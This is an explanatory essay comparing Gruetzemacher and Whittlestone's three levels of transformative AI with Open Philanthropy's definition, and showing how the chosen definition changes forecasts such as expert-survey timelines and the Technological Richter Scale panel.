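# Narrowly transformative, transformative and radically transformative AI: Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels

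## The three levels and the historical cases behind them

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be very large. Because the term describes consequences, people can use it to talk about advanced AI without first agreeing on how closely a machine must match a human mind. Its weakness is that "very large" is vague. In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone (2022) tried to make it more precise by proposing three levels. The lowest, narrowly transformative AI, is modelled on nuclear weapons; the middle, called simply transformative AI, on electricity; and the highest, radically transformative AI, on the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

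The older terms, "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", describe a system's abilities. Our World in Data, an online publication on global problems, likewise defines human-level AI by comparison with a person's capabilities and transformative AI by its effect on the world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that the ability terms are poorly defined and may focus on the wrong thing. A system could fall well short of human cognition and still change society a great deal. For example, it could be used for surveillance that makes authoritarian rule much harder to overthrow.

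"Transformative" had its own problem, though, because people used it for changes of very different sizes. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the word for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2018 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published an *AI Transformation Playbook* for company executives. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative when one means a firm's new software and the other means a change on the scale of the invention of farming.

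### General-purpose technologies

Much of the framework comes from the economics of general-purpose technologies, an idea that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, economists who study AI, draw on Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's notion of an enabling technology, one that opens opportunities for other inventors instead of solving a single problem outright. Electric motors were useful in themselves, but their larger effect came from the machines, factory layouts and household appliances that people designed around them.

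*AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the usual traits of a general-purpose technology: it applies across many industries, keeps improving, and combines well with other innovations. The paper says AI has all three, and that its largest economic effects may well be indirect, through the innovations it makes possible. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting the bulb. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level, but growth fell back to its old rate. A general-purpose technology such as the dynamo, which generates electric current, keeps prompting new products and so raises growth for longer.

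Economists disagree about whether the definition of a general-purpose technology should include its economic effects. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define these technologies by their technical characteristics alone, and even include some single-purpose technologies. On their definition, showing that AI is a general-purpose technology would not show how much AI will change society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, by contrast, sort technologies by what they could do to society. So the familiar claim that AI is a general-purpose technology "like electricity" is different from the claim that AI is transformative at the middle level, though the two are easy to confuse.

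### The tests and the definitions

All three levels require practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available by that time. For example, it is physically possible for a country to give up electricity, but nobody could make it happen. The idea is close to what economists call lock-in, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the standard example, Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard, a layout that survived because typists and manufacturers had already committed to it. Irreversibility can't be the only test, because the QWERTY layout is very hard to replace even though it changes almost nothing.

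Two further tests therefore measure the size of a change. Breadth is how many aspects of life and society it affects, and extremity is how large it is relative to the period in which it happens.

Narrowly transformative AI is any AI technology or application that could bring practically irreversible change mainly within one domain, such as warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life. Radically transformative AI must meet that standard and also either change measures of human progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or reverse trends that people had thought irreversible.

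| Level | Breadth | Extremity | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain | No separate threshold | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI (middle level) | Most important aspects of life | No separate threshold | Electricity |
| Radically transformative AI | Most important aspects of life | On the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a reversal of trends thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

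Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three levels without specifying whether the change is good, and they hold that each level could turn out very well or very badly.

In a 2020 draft, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also discussed what AI at each level might look like. Their examples were surveillance tools and lethal autonomous weapons for the narrow level, widespread use of learning algorithms for the middle level, and human-level AI for the top level. They offered these as hypotheses and anticipated two objections. Autonomous weapons might start a war between great powers, which would have effects far beyond the narrow level, and some readers would doubt that even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution on its own.

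### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution

No group can reverse the change nuclear weapons brought to the world, although a single country can reverse it for itself. South Africa dismantled its arsenal around 1990, but the rest of the world still faced the possibility of nuclear war because the knowledge and the other arsenals survived. Nuclear weapons therefore pass the test of irreversibility only if the test is whether a change can be reversed for everyone.

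Nuclear weapons fall short on breadth because they transformed warfare and relations among the great powers but left farming, schooling and most paid work much as they had been. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that nuclear weapons do not seem to have led, at least directly, to more broadly transformative technologies. By contrast, Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, places the nuclear revolution alongside the industrial revolution as a benchmark for what AI might do. That comparison makes sense for judging how far a technology can rearrange power among states, but less so for judging how many parts of ordinary life it touches.

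Electricity easily meets the middle-level test's requirement for breadth. It changed lighting, manufacturing, communication, housework and medicine, and a society that has reorganised itself around it cannot go back. These changes took decades. The first central power stations opened in the 1880s, but in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) date the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to after the First World War, when factories had worked out and adopted a new way of organising production around the dynamo. Anyone applying the test to electricity in 1900 would have had to judge it by its potential, because most of the measurable gain had not yet arrived.

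Electricity falls short of the top level because the change it brought was not extreme enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on J. Bradford De Long's estimates of world output from one million BC onwards, and on the work of the historian Ian Morris, who scored societies over thousands of years on traits that include their capacity to make war. Both series are almost flat for most of history and then rise steeply with industrialisation. Electricity arrived after this rise had begun and helped to keep growth going, but neither series has a second upturn of the same size.

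Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a 2017 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, titled *There was only one industrial revolution*. Historians also speak of a second industrial revolution between 1870 and 1914, centred on electricity, and later writers have announced a third and a fourth. The scheme depends on Muehlhauser's reading of history, or one close to it, because if those labels were right, electricity would belong to an industrial revolution and the boundary between the middle and top levels would disappear.

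Judging how extreme a change was relative to its own period also affects how the cases compare. According to the encyclopedia article *General purpose technology*, the steam engine raised labour productivity by 0.34% a year, and information technology raised it by 0.6% a year between 1995 and 2005. Steam was still the more extreme change for its time. Its 0.34% a year compounds to about 40% over a century, and it came into a world where output per person had barely moved for most of recorded history, while information technology came into economies where yearly growth was already expected. The agricultural revolution qualifies by the same reasoning. It took thousands of years, which is very slow by modern standards, but the change was enormous compared with the hunter-gatherer past.

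### How the scheme changed between drafts

In their 2019 draft, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used only two of the three levels, transformative and radically transformative AI, and measured them on three dimensions: generality (roughly, how widely a change spreads), fundamentality (how deep it goes) and extremity. They also counted nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The economist Vernon Ruttan, in a book on military procurement, likewise listed nuclear energy among six general-purpose technologies, alongside computers and aircraft.

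The 2020 draft added the narrow level and placed nuclear weapons in it. This improved on the two-level scheme, under which a technology that had irreversibly changed one domain had to be classed either with electricity or as not transformative. Neither description fits the atomic bomb. The draft also changed the example from nuclear power, which produces electricity with many possible uses, to nuclear weapons, which have one use.

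The published version also added a clause about reversing trends to the definition of radically transformative AI. AI could now reach this level by reversing a trend, as well as by moving the measures of progress on the scale of the two great revolutions. A late draft gives the effects of colonialism as an example. Many people have regarded the resulting inequality between nations as locked in, and radically transformative AI might erase it or entrench it further.

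### Where the logic strains

Breadth and extremity are separate dimensions, so in principle there should be a category for change that is narrow but extreme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave it out because breadth and extremity usually vary together. That is a fair generalisation about history, but nuclear weapons, their own historical example for the narrow level, look like a clear exception. They multiplied the destructive power of armies many times over, which would almost certainly show up in an index of war-making capacity, one of the two measures used to show how extreme the industrial revolution was. Without this category, a modest but permanent change to schooling gets the same label as an enormous change to warfare, though a government would hardly want to prepare for them in the same way.

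The word "potential" creates another difficulty. An AI system belongs to a level if it *could* bring about the change in question. This lets people apply the scheme before the effects appear, which is what makes it useful to anyone trying to prepare, but it also means that almost nothing can refute a classification. If someone calls a system transformative in 2026 and daily life looks much the same in 2046, they can say that the system had the potential but regulation, bad luck or slow adoption prevented the change.

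The historical cases are less useful than they could be because the scheme classifies them by what happened, not by what could have happened. Nuclear weapons are at the narrow level because there was never a full-scale nuclear war. Such a war would have irreversibly changed most important aspects of life and lowered every measure of human progress, so nuclear weapons are not narrow when judged by their potential. An analyst who treats AI weapons as the modern counterpart of nuclear weapons therefore has to choose whether to judge them by their likely effects, as in the analogy, or by their possible effects, as in the definition, and this choice can change the level they are assigned.

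One repair would be to tie potential to things people can observe now. Bekar and colleagues do something similar for general-purpose technologies by looking at technical characteristics, and they accept that some marginal cases will stay uncertain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that economists could help define breadth and extremity more objectively, for instance by studying how far AI at each level could substitute for other factors of production, such as human labour. They leave this to future work, so careful readers can still disagree about what counts as "most important aspects of life" and have no agreed way to settle it.

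Under the reversal clause, radically transformative AI can reverse changes that were practically irreversible. This is consistent because the definition refers to the will, knowledge and resources available by a given time, so a trend can be beyond anyone's power to reverse in 2000 and within reach in 2050. A claim that a change is practically irreversible therefore needs a date, and a change that qualified for the narrow or middle level might no longer qualify when better tools arrive. The clause also refers to what people had *thought* irreversible, so a technology's level depends partly on how pessimistic people were beforehand. Someone who always believed that global inequality could be undone with enough effort would have less reason to call the AI that undid it radically transformative.

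### One technology or a cluster

The narrow and middle levels are each modeled on a technology, while the top level is modeled on two historical periods, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noticed this difference and wrote that there is no clear evidence or consensus that any single technology has alone brought about change on that scale. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social factors. Yet they also wrote that a single critical technology at least initially drove each revolution, with the domestication of plants driving the first and steam power the second. These claims are compatible, because a technology can start a revolution without bringing it about alone. But they suggest different things for a forecaster to watch for, either a single breakthrough or several technologies that begin to reinforce each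 other.

The historical record supports the case for steam less strongly than the second statement implies. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), one of the works on general-purpose technologies that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar deny that such technologies were the driving force behind the Industrial Revolution. Steam had a large effect on productivity only after a substantial lag, and some economic historians consider the main feature of that revolution to be a new method of invention that permanently sped up technical progress. A feature from the International Monetary Fund (IMF 2025) treats the same history as a reason to expect that AI's full economic impact will also be slow to arrive.

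The hardest boundary to draw in the scheme is between transformative and radically transformative AI. Steam and electricity are both textbook general-purpose technologies, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) groups them together as precedents for AI as ordinary technological progress, in contrast to a "singularity" that would make familiar trends and laws obsolete. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, however, put electricity at the middle level and associate steam with the top. They ask why the two led to change on different scales but leave the question open. Without an answer, nobody can say with much confidence which of the two a new general-purpose technology will resemble.

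Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that AI may avoid this problem because it is less a single technology than a method underlying a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. A single AI technology, such as human-level AI, might then be enough to reach the top level, or several lesser ones might reach it together. The economist Perez (2024), who studies long waves of technological change, groups the technologies differently. In her account, AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors and computers, and all of them belong to one digital transformation. The next technological revolution might combine AI with biotechnology and new materials. If Perez is right, AI could contribute to a change on the scale of the top level without causing it, and the definition includes no rule for deciding how much of the change to attribute to AI.

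Ben Garfinkel, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thank for comments on their work, uses two similar categories in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023). He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the digital computer, and that it could also become a "revolutionary technology", with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as its closest analogues. These categories correspond fairly well to the middle and top levels. Garfinkel adds that AI would probably bring on a period of unusually profound change if it ultimately supplanted human labour in most domains. This claim is easier to check than a general prediction of radical change, because people can observe which jobs AI takes over. But the condition can't be necessary for a revolution, since steam power did not replace human labour in most domains. It is also narrower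 than the top level, which an AI could reach by reversing some entrenched trend while most people kept their jobs.

Garfinkel also expects slower change, arguing that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, militaries and politics very gradually and unevenly because of the many frictions in their way. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI might bring change on the scale of electricity in a much shorter time, since so many existing information technologies already incorporate it. When earlier general-purpose technologies automated jobs, entrepreneurs had time to find new uses for the freed labour, and they worried that a fast enough transition to AI might not allow this.

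## Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI" compared with the three levels

Holden Karnofsky (2016) had already defined "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he helped to found, when Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave the name to their middle level. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he used it to mean AI with a much larger effect than electricity had.

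### Karnofsky's two definitions

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and its definition of "transformative AI" came from how it chose causes. It asked how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and what the most extreme outcomes might be, even unlikely ones. In American policy, this had led it to look at reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky went further and asked whether it could compare with the most significant developments in history. The two that came to mind were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He left open whether a machine would have consciousness or emotions, because that had no bearing on the question.

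His short definition covers AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or more significant than, either revolution. Because this left a great deal to judgement, he added a longer one, which AI satisfies by meeting at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
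- AI systems can perform the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs condition is the easiest to check. Its baseline is fixed at 2016, so new occupations don't change it, and it concerns what AI systems can do at a given price, regardless of how employers use them. The conditions on research and on AI-centred technology still depend on a comparison with the great revolutions, and people may not agree on that comparison until decades afterwards.

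Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, AI might become able to do most jobs while laws and customs kept people in them. The AI would then meet the longer definition but not the short one, because it would not have precipitated a transition. Still, he thought AI that met the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one too.

He also meant the term to be mostly looser than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". It could include, for instance, a system that sped up science enormously but was poor at many things people do easily.

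### Why readers misread the term

Three years later, Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition without knowing Open Philanthropy's work misunderstood it. He suspected this was partly because people talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change.

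To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did in response to the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or what are called the second and third industrial revolutions. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later cited similar evidence, naming physical health, economic well-being, energy capture and technological empowerment as measures that changed course with industrialisation.

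Muehlhauser based his claim on his organisation's experience, not on a survey of readers. The claim is still fairly good evidence, because he was admitting that his own employer's wording had failed.

### The two schemes point by point

| Point of comparison | Open Philanthropy's sense | The three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | At least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Anything from one domain of life up to the scale of those revolutions |
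| Link between AI and the change | AI "precipitates" it | AI has the "potential to lead to" it |
| Irreversibility | Not part of the definition | A requirement at every level |
| Jobs and wages | AI able to do most 2016 jobs, or work earning over half of world wages, is enough | No threshold |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Count only if they drive a transition on the largest scale | Can count as narrowly transformative |

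Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI" corresponds closely but not exactly to radically transformative AI, the paper's top level. The paper's middle level is also called "transformative AI", but a technology like electricity would qualify for it. AI that reversed a trend people had thought irreversible could count as radically transformative under the paper's reversal clause, even without changing average incomes or life expectancy very much. To meet Karnofsky's definition, the reversal would also have to be as significant as industrialisation.

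The two definitions differ less than the words "precipitates" and "potential to lead to" suggest. Under the short definition, AI has to bring the transition about, so nobody can be certain that a system qualifies until the transition is under way. The jobs condition, however, is a test of ability, and an AI system could pass it on the day of its release. Like the word "potential" in the paper, it lets people judge a system before the effects appear. Unlike Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, Karnofsky attached a number to the ability in question.

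Karnofsky described the two revolutions as permanent changes in the nature of civilisation, but he did not make permanence a condition for transformative AI. Suppose AI multiplied the world's output for twenty years, after which governments agreed to dismantle it and living standards fell back to their earlier level. Historians might well call that a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. But in the three-level scheme, it would not count as transformative even at the narrow level, because the change was not practically irreversible.

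The two schemes describe much the same future for jobs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought radically transformative AI would probably develop from systems able to perform most economically relevant tasks. Citing Karnofsky, they also mentioned AI that automates substantial parts of science. These resemble Karnofsky's conditions on jobs and research, but their paper treats them as plausible routes to the top level, not as part of its definition. Karnofsky's conditions are therefore more useful to a forecaster who wants a question with a definite answer.

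The paper is more useful for surveillance and weapons. Karnofsky wrote that whether a dramatic leap in surveillance would count as transformative depended on how it played out. If its effects were smaller than those of the great revolutions, he had no name for it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued that wider use of the AI that already existed when they wrote could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of states. They agreed that such effects fall far short of Karnofsky's threshold. A government might still reasonably want to prepare for them, and it can use the narrow level to classify them.

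### One forecast, two readings

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at no less than 10%, and highly confident that it would arrive at at least 1%. The estimate used his longer definition and drew heavily on undocumented conversations with a few AI researchers. He warned that there was no solid basis for such an estimate. The breadth of the definition also affected the figure, because he counted many possible paths to transformative AI, including some that would not require machines to replicate most of what human brains do.

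A reader who takes "transformative" to mean "as important as electricity" will think Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that AI would become a major general-purpose technology by 2036. His forecast does imply this, since AI that matched the industrial revolution would almost certainly also have permanently changed most important aspects of life. But this is a much weaker claim than his. Someone who thought in 2016 that AI had, say, a 60% chance of being at least as important as electricity by 2036 could have agreed with Karnofsky completely. The reader would compare that 60% with Karnofsky's 10% and wrongly conclude that he was rather sceptical about AI.

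A reader who misunderstands the term would also misjudge why the forecast mattered. It gave a ten per cent chance of something that has happened perhaps twice in ten thousand years, which is startling. The same chance of something that has happened several times in the last two centuries would be modest, and an odd reason to reorganise a grantmaker's priorities. Karnofsky said that AI would probably still have been a focus area without this forecast, but that he needed it to justify the high priority he planned to give AI.

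The same misreading would cause errors in checking the forecast in 2036. If AI had spread through every industry and raised productivity, a reader who made this mistake would conclude that the forecast had come true. That evidence would not be enough under Karnofsky's definition. One would have to check, for instance, whether AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 at a comparable cost.

Muehlhauser added that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full effects to be visible within the forecast period. It thought AI developments might more or less lock them in, just as the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come. So the forecast would not be refuted either if daily life still looked familiar in 2036. The word "potential" causes the same difficulty in the three-level scheme, and the jobs condition is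 the best protection against it.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote that it seemed plausible that transformative AI, by which they meant the middle level, would arise over the next decade. A reader used to Open Philanthropy's sense can make the opposite mistake and think they were predicting a new industrial revolution within ten years. But they also noted that many people think radically transformative AI is centuries away or impossible.

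### A definition that mixes the two

Convergence Analysis, a research group that builds scenarios of the future of AI, conflated the two senses in a 2024 post. The group wanted a milestone for its scenarios and chose transformative AI, partly because it considered the term well defined. It quoted the paper's middle-level definition without mentioning the other two levels. It then introduced a later definition by Karnofsky with the word "similarly", and added one from the research group Epoch that refers to a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

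Convergence Analysis later used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as "loose benchmarks" and defined transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". This wording is close to the paper's middle level, which also requires irreversible and broad change, but the benchmarks belong to the top level. Electricity would fit the wording but fall short of the benchmarks, so the definition leaves unclear whether AI that reaches only the middle level counts as transformative.

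The group's examples suggest that it mostly meant the larger kind of change. They include an end to scarcity, an extremely stable totalitarian regime and a virus that kills nearly everyone. The ambiguity therefore matters little in the post. It could matter more in later work, because Convergence Analysis argued that research priorities should depend on how soon transformative AI arrives and announced a review of the evidence on dates. Estimates for an electricity-sized change and for a new industrial revolution concern different events, but a reviewer using a definition that fits both would have no reason to separate them.

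### Coefficient Giving's usage in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy did not adopt the paper's terminology. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* described "transformative" progress as leading to changes at least as large as those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The same sentence appears in the document of the same title from Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving.

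The definition also affects who can get funding. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excluded projects that were not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving wanted to address impacts on the scale of "transformative AI", and the request linked to a definition of the term. An applicant who took it to mean AI with an impact comparable to electricity's could have spent time on a proposal that had little chance.

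Elsewhere the organisation uses the phrase without defining it. In October 2025 it renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had wrongly concluded that the organisation was broadly opposed to AI development, because its AI grants went mainly towards reducing risks, and that the new name better covered everything it wanted to support, including work on AI's benefits. The update does not specify how large a change "transformative" implies, although Muehlhauser had already said that most newcomers misread the term. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving likewise wrote on the home page of *Project Tailwind*, its call for new AI safety initiatives, that the world was not ready for transformative AI, without explaining the term.

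Coefficient Giving's call for proposals *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, also from 2026, uses the term somewhat more loosely. It offered $10–30 million for work on outcomes that fall short of catastrophe but are "still discontinuous" with the past. Some of its scenarios, such as explosive economic growth or decades of biological progress within a few years, would reach the top level. In another, AI automates call centres and outsourced software work, closing off a route by which poorer countries have grown richer. That would matter a great deal to those countries but need not amount to a new industrial revolution.

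### Whether the paper should have reused the name

The paper's three levels usefully separate predictions that people had been making with the one word "transformative". Scholars were also using meanings other than Open Philanthropy's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list a 2018 definition by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, which covers AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This definition describes what AI can do and leaves out its effects.

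The misreadings that Muehlhauser reported also support the paper's case. If most newcomers take "transformative" to mean something smaller than the industrial revolution, the middle level is closer to their understanding of the word. Muehlhauser himself called it legitimate to use the word for smaller effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone saw another advantage in a term that people could use to discuss very large effects even if they thought the top level impossible.

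Open Philanthropy had spent years making forecasts and grants under its own definition before Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper appeared, and the paper cannot change what the term means in those earlier documents. Readers now have to work out which sense a writer intends, often from the date or the writer's affiliations. The older sense remained standard in some places. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Transformative AI*, last updated in September 2023, gives only Karnofsky's definitions.

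Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add a third use of "transformative AI" by applying the term both to the middle level and to all three levels together. As a result, narrowly transformative AI is sometimes a kind of transformative AI and sometimes a level below it. Calling the middle level "broadly transformative AI" would have avoided this. That name pairs well with "narrowly transformative AI" and would have left the unmodified phrase to cover the whole range. The levels were worth distinguishing, but it was a mistake to give the middle one a name already used for something larger.

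## Forecasting: how the chosen level changes the answer

Nobody can score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive until the forecaster has specified how large a change counts, how to measure it, and the date by which it must happen. The Brier score, a common scoring method, is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. People can't calculate the score if they disagree about whether the event happened.

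Forecasters who choose the same level can still be predicting different events, because a technology's potential, its deployment and its realised impact are distinct. If the level is change on the scale of electricity, one forecaster might predict when an AI system capable of causing such a change will exist, another when most firms will use it, and another when the economy and daily life will have changed. With electricity, the surge in American manufacturing productivity came roughly four decades after the first central power stations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by potential, so by their definitions transformative AI could arrive long before its effects.

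### A threshold based on work

Forecasters can define the event more precisely by how much human work AI can do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences, two in Stockholm and one in Prague devoted to human-level AI, and received 164 complete responses.

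They kept the term "transformative AI" out of the questionnaire and asked about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people did for pay at the time. Respondents estimated how many years it would be until AI could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical person. For the 90% and 99% levels, they answered separately for a collection of specialised systems and for a single, broadly capable system. The table gives the median answers, in years from 2018.

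| What AI can feasibly do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, specialised systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, specialised systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, specialised systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Raising the threshold from half of all tasks to 99% moves the experts' median date for a 50% chance from 2028 to 2068. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated all five scenarios as forms of transformative AI, so a journalist could have reported either date as the experts' forecast for transformative AI.

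The 50% threshold is a rough measure. The definition requires AI to replace people, but respondents estimated only when AI could feasibly do the tasks. The questions also counted distinct tasks without weighting them by how many people do them or what those people earn. Driving a lorry and tuning a harpsichord would each count once, so half of all tasks could be much more or much less than half of all work. Karnofsky's jobs condition avoids this problem by counting full-time jobs or wages.

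Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was substantially ambiguous, so they used several scenarios. They wrote that the study supported no conclusions about economic impact, but they also concluded that society should expect a transformative impact by the end of the decade. That conclusion goes further than their data, which concern feasibility.

The forecasts also depended on who answered. Respondents at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the other two conferences. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer that amounted to "never". Wording can affect forecasts even more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and others in which the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. The median date was 120 years away for AI that outperforms humans at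 all jobs, even though Grace's team had worded that question to be logically equivalent to the first.

### The expert panel and Silver's scale

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a survey that includes a question about realised impact. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy who make forecasts every month. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions.

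The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver introduced in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level has about ten times the impact of the one below. Panellists divided their probability among the top six levels to forecast AI's "net impact on human society" at the end of 2040.

| Level | Description and examples given to panellists | Experts, April–May 2026 | Closest level in the paper |
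|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Important within its category: a leading brand of windshield wipers | 30% for Levels 5–7 together | None |
| 6 | Technology of the year: the VCR | | None |
| 7 | Technology of the decade: credit cards, social media | | None |
| 8 | Technology of the century: electricity, automobiles | 35% | Transformative AI (middle level) |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium: agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | Radically transformative AI |
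| 10 | Epoch-defining event: the rise of humans | 11% | Radically transformative AI |

Neither Silver nor the panel uses Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's terms, so the right-hand column is only an inference from the examples.

In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, experts gave an average probability of 63% to Level 8 or above and 32% to Level 9 or above. The public gave 43% and 22%. The figures in the table come from the eighth wave, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Together they give a 70% chance that AI's impact will be at least as large as electricity's, but only a 35% chance that it will be at least as large as agriculture's. By these forecasts, AI will probably be transformative by 2040 in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle sense, but probably not in Open Philanthropy's.

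Confusing the two levels would also distort any later assessment of the experts' accuracy. Suppose that by 2040 AI has become exactly as important as electricity. Their 70% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09 and their 35% forecast about 0.12, both much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A reader who took 35% to be their forecast for an electricity-sized impact would give them 0.42 and think they had done badly.

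The most likely level is also a poor guide to the average size of the impact. If each step is a factor of ten, Level 10 accounts for about 80% of the expected impact in the experts' forecast, despite having a probability of only 11%. A government that weighted outcomes by their size would therefore focus mainly on something larger than the industrial revolution, rather than on the most likely outcome, an impact comparable to that of electricity.

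Between the two waves, the probability of at least Level 8 rose by seven percentage points and that of at least Level 9 by three. The two waves did not have identical respondents, but forecasts also rose among people who took part in both. In this group, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered Level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Much of the change therefore came from a growing expectation that AI would match electricity.

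The panel's organisers will never score this question because they consider it inherently subjective. Instead, they offered prizes for the best written explanations. In their explanations, some panellists argued that AI had already reached Level 8 in advanced economies, while others placed it at Level 5 or 6 and called it an extension of the internet. People who disagree this much about AI's present level are unlikely to agree on the outcome in 2040.

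Panellists also forecast capabilities separately. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. This meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel did reach that agreement before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 20%, well below the 35% chance of an agriculture-sized impact by 2040. This is a crude estimate because it combines medians, but it suggests that many experts think, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had argued, that AI could change society that much without passing such a demanding test of ability.

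Panellists also estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in AI capabilities when asked in 2030. The average expert's estimate was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues report as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The two can differ. An expert certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would give "rapid" almost no chance of being the panel's most common answer.

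### Where the match with the paper fails

Silver's scale has only one dimension, so it can't separate breadth from extremity. A technology can reach a high level by changing many parts of life moderately or one part enormously. Narrowly transformative AI therefore has no level of its own. Level 6 covers inventions that disrupt their own field, but its example is the VCR, which changed home entertainment for a while and then disappeared.

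The two schemes rank nuclear weapons very differently. In the passage that thezvi quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Silver puts them at Level 9, beside agriculture and the printing press. He concedes that their effect on daily life may not be obvious, but argues that they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put them at their lowest level. The panel's question did not mention nuclear weapons, so nobody knows where its members would have placed them. An expert who expected AI to resemble the atomic bomb could reasonably have chosen Level 9, so the 35% may include some futures that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would call only narrowly transformative.

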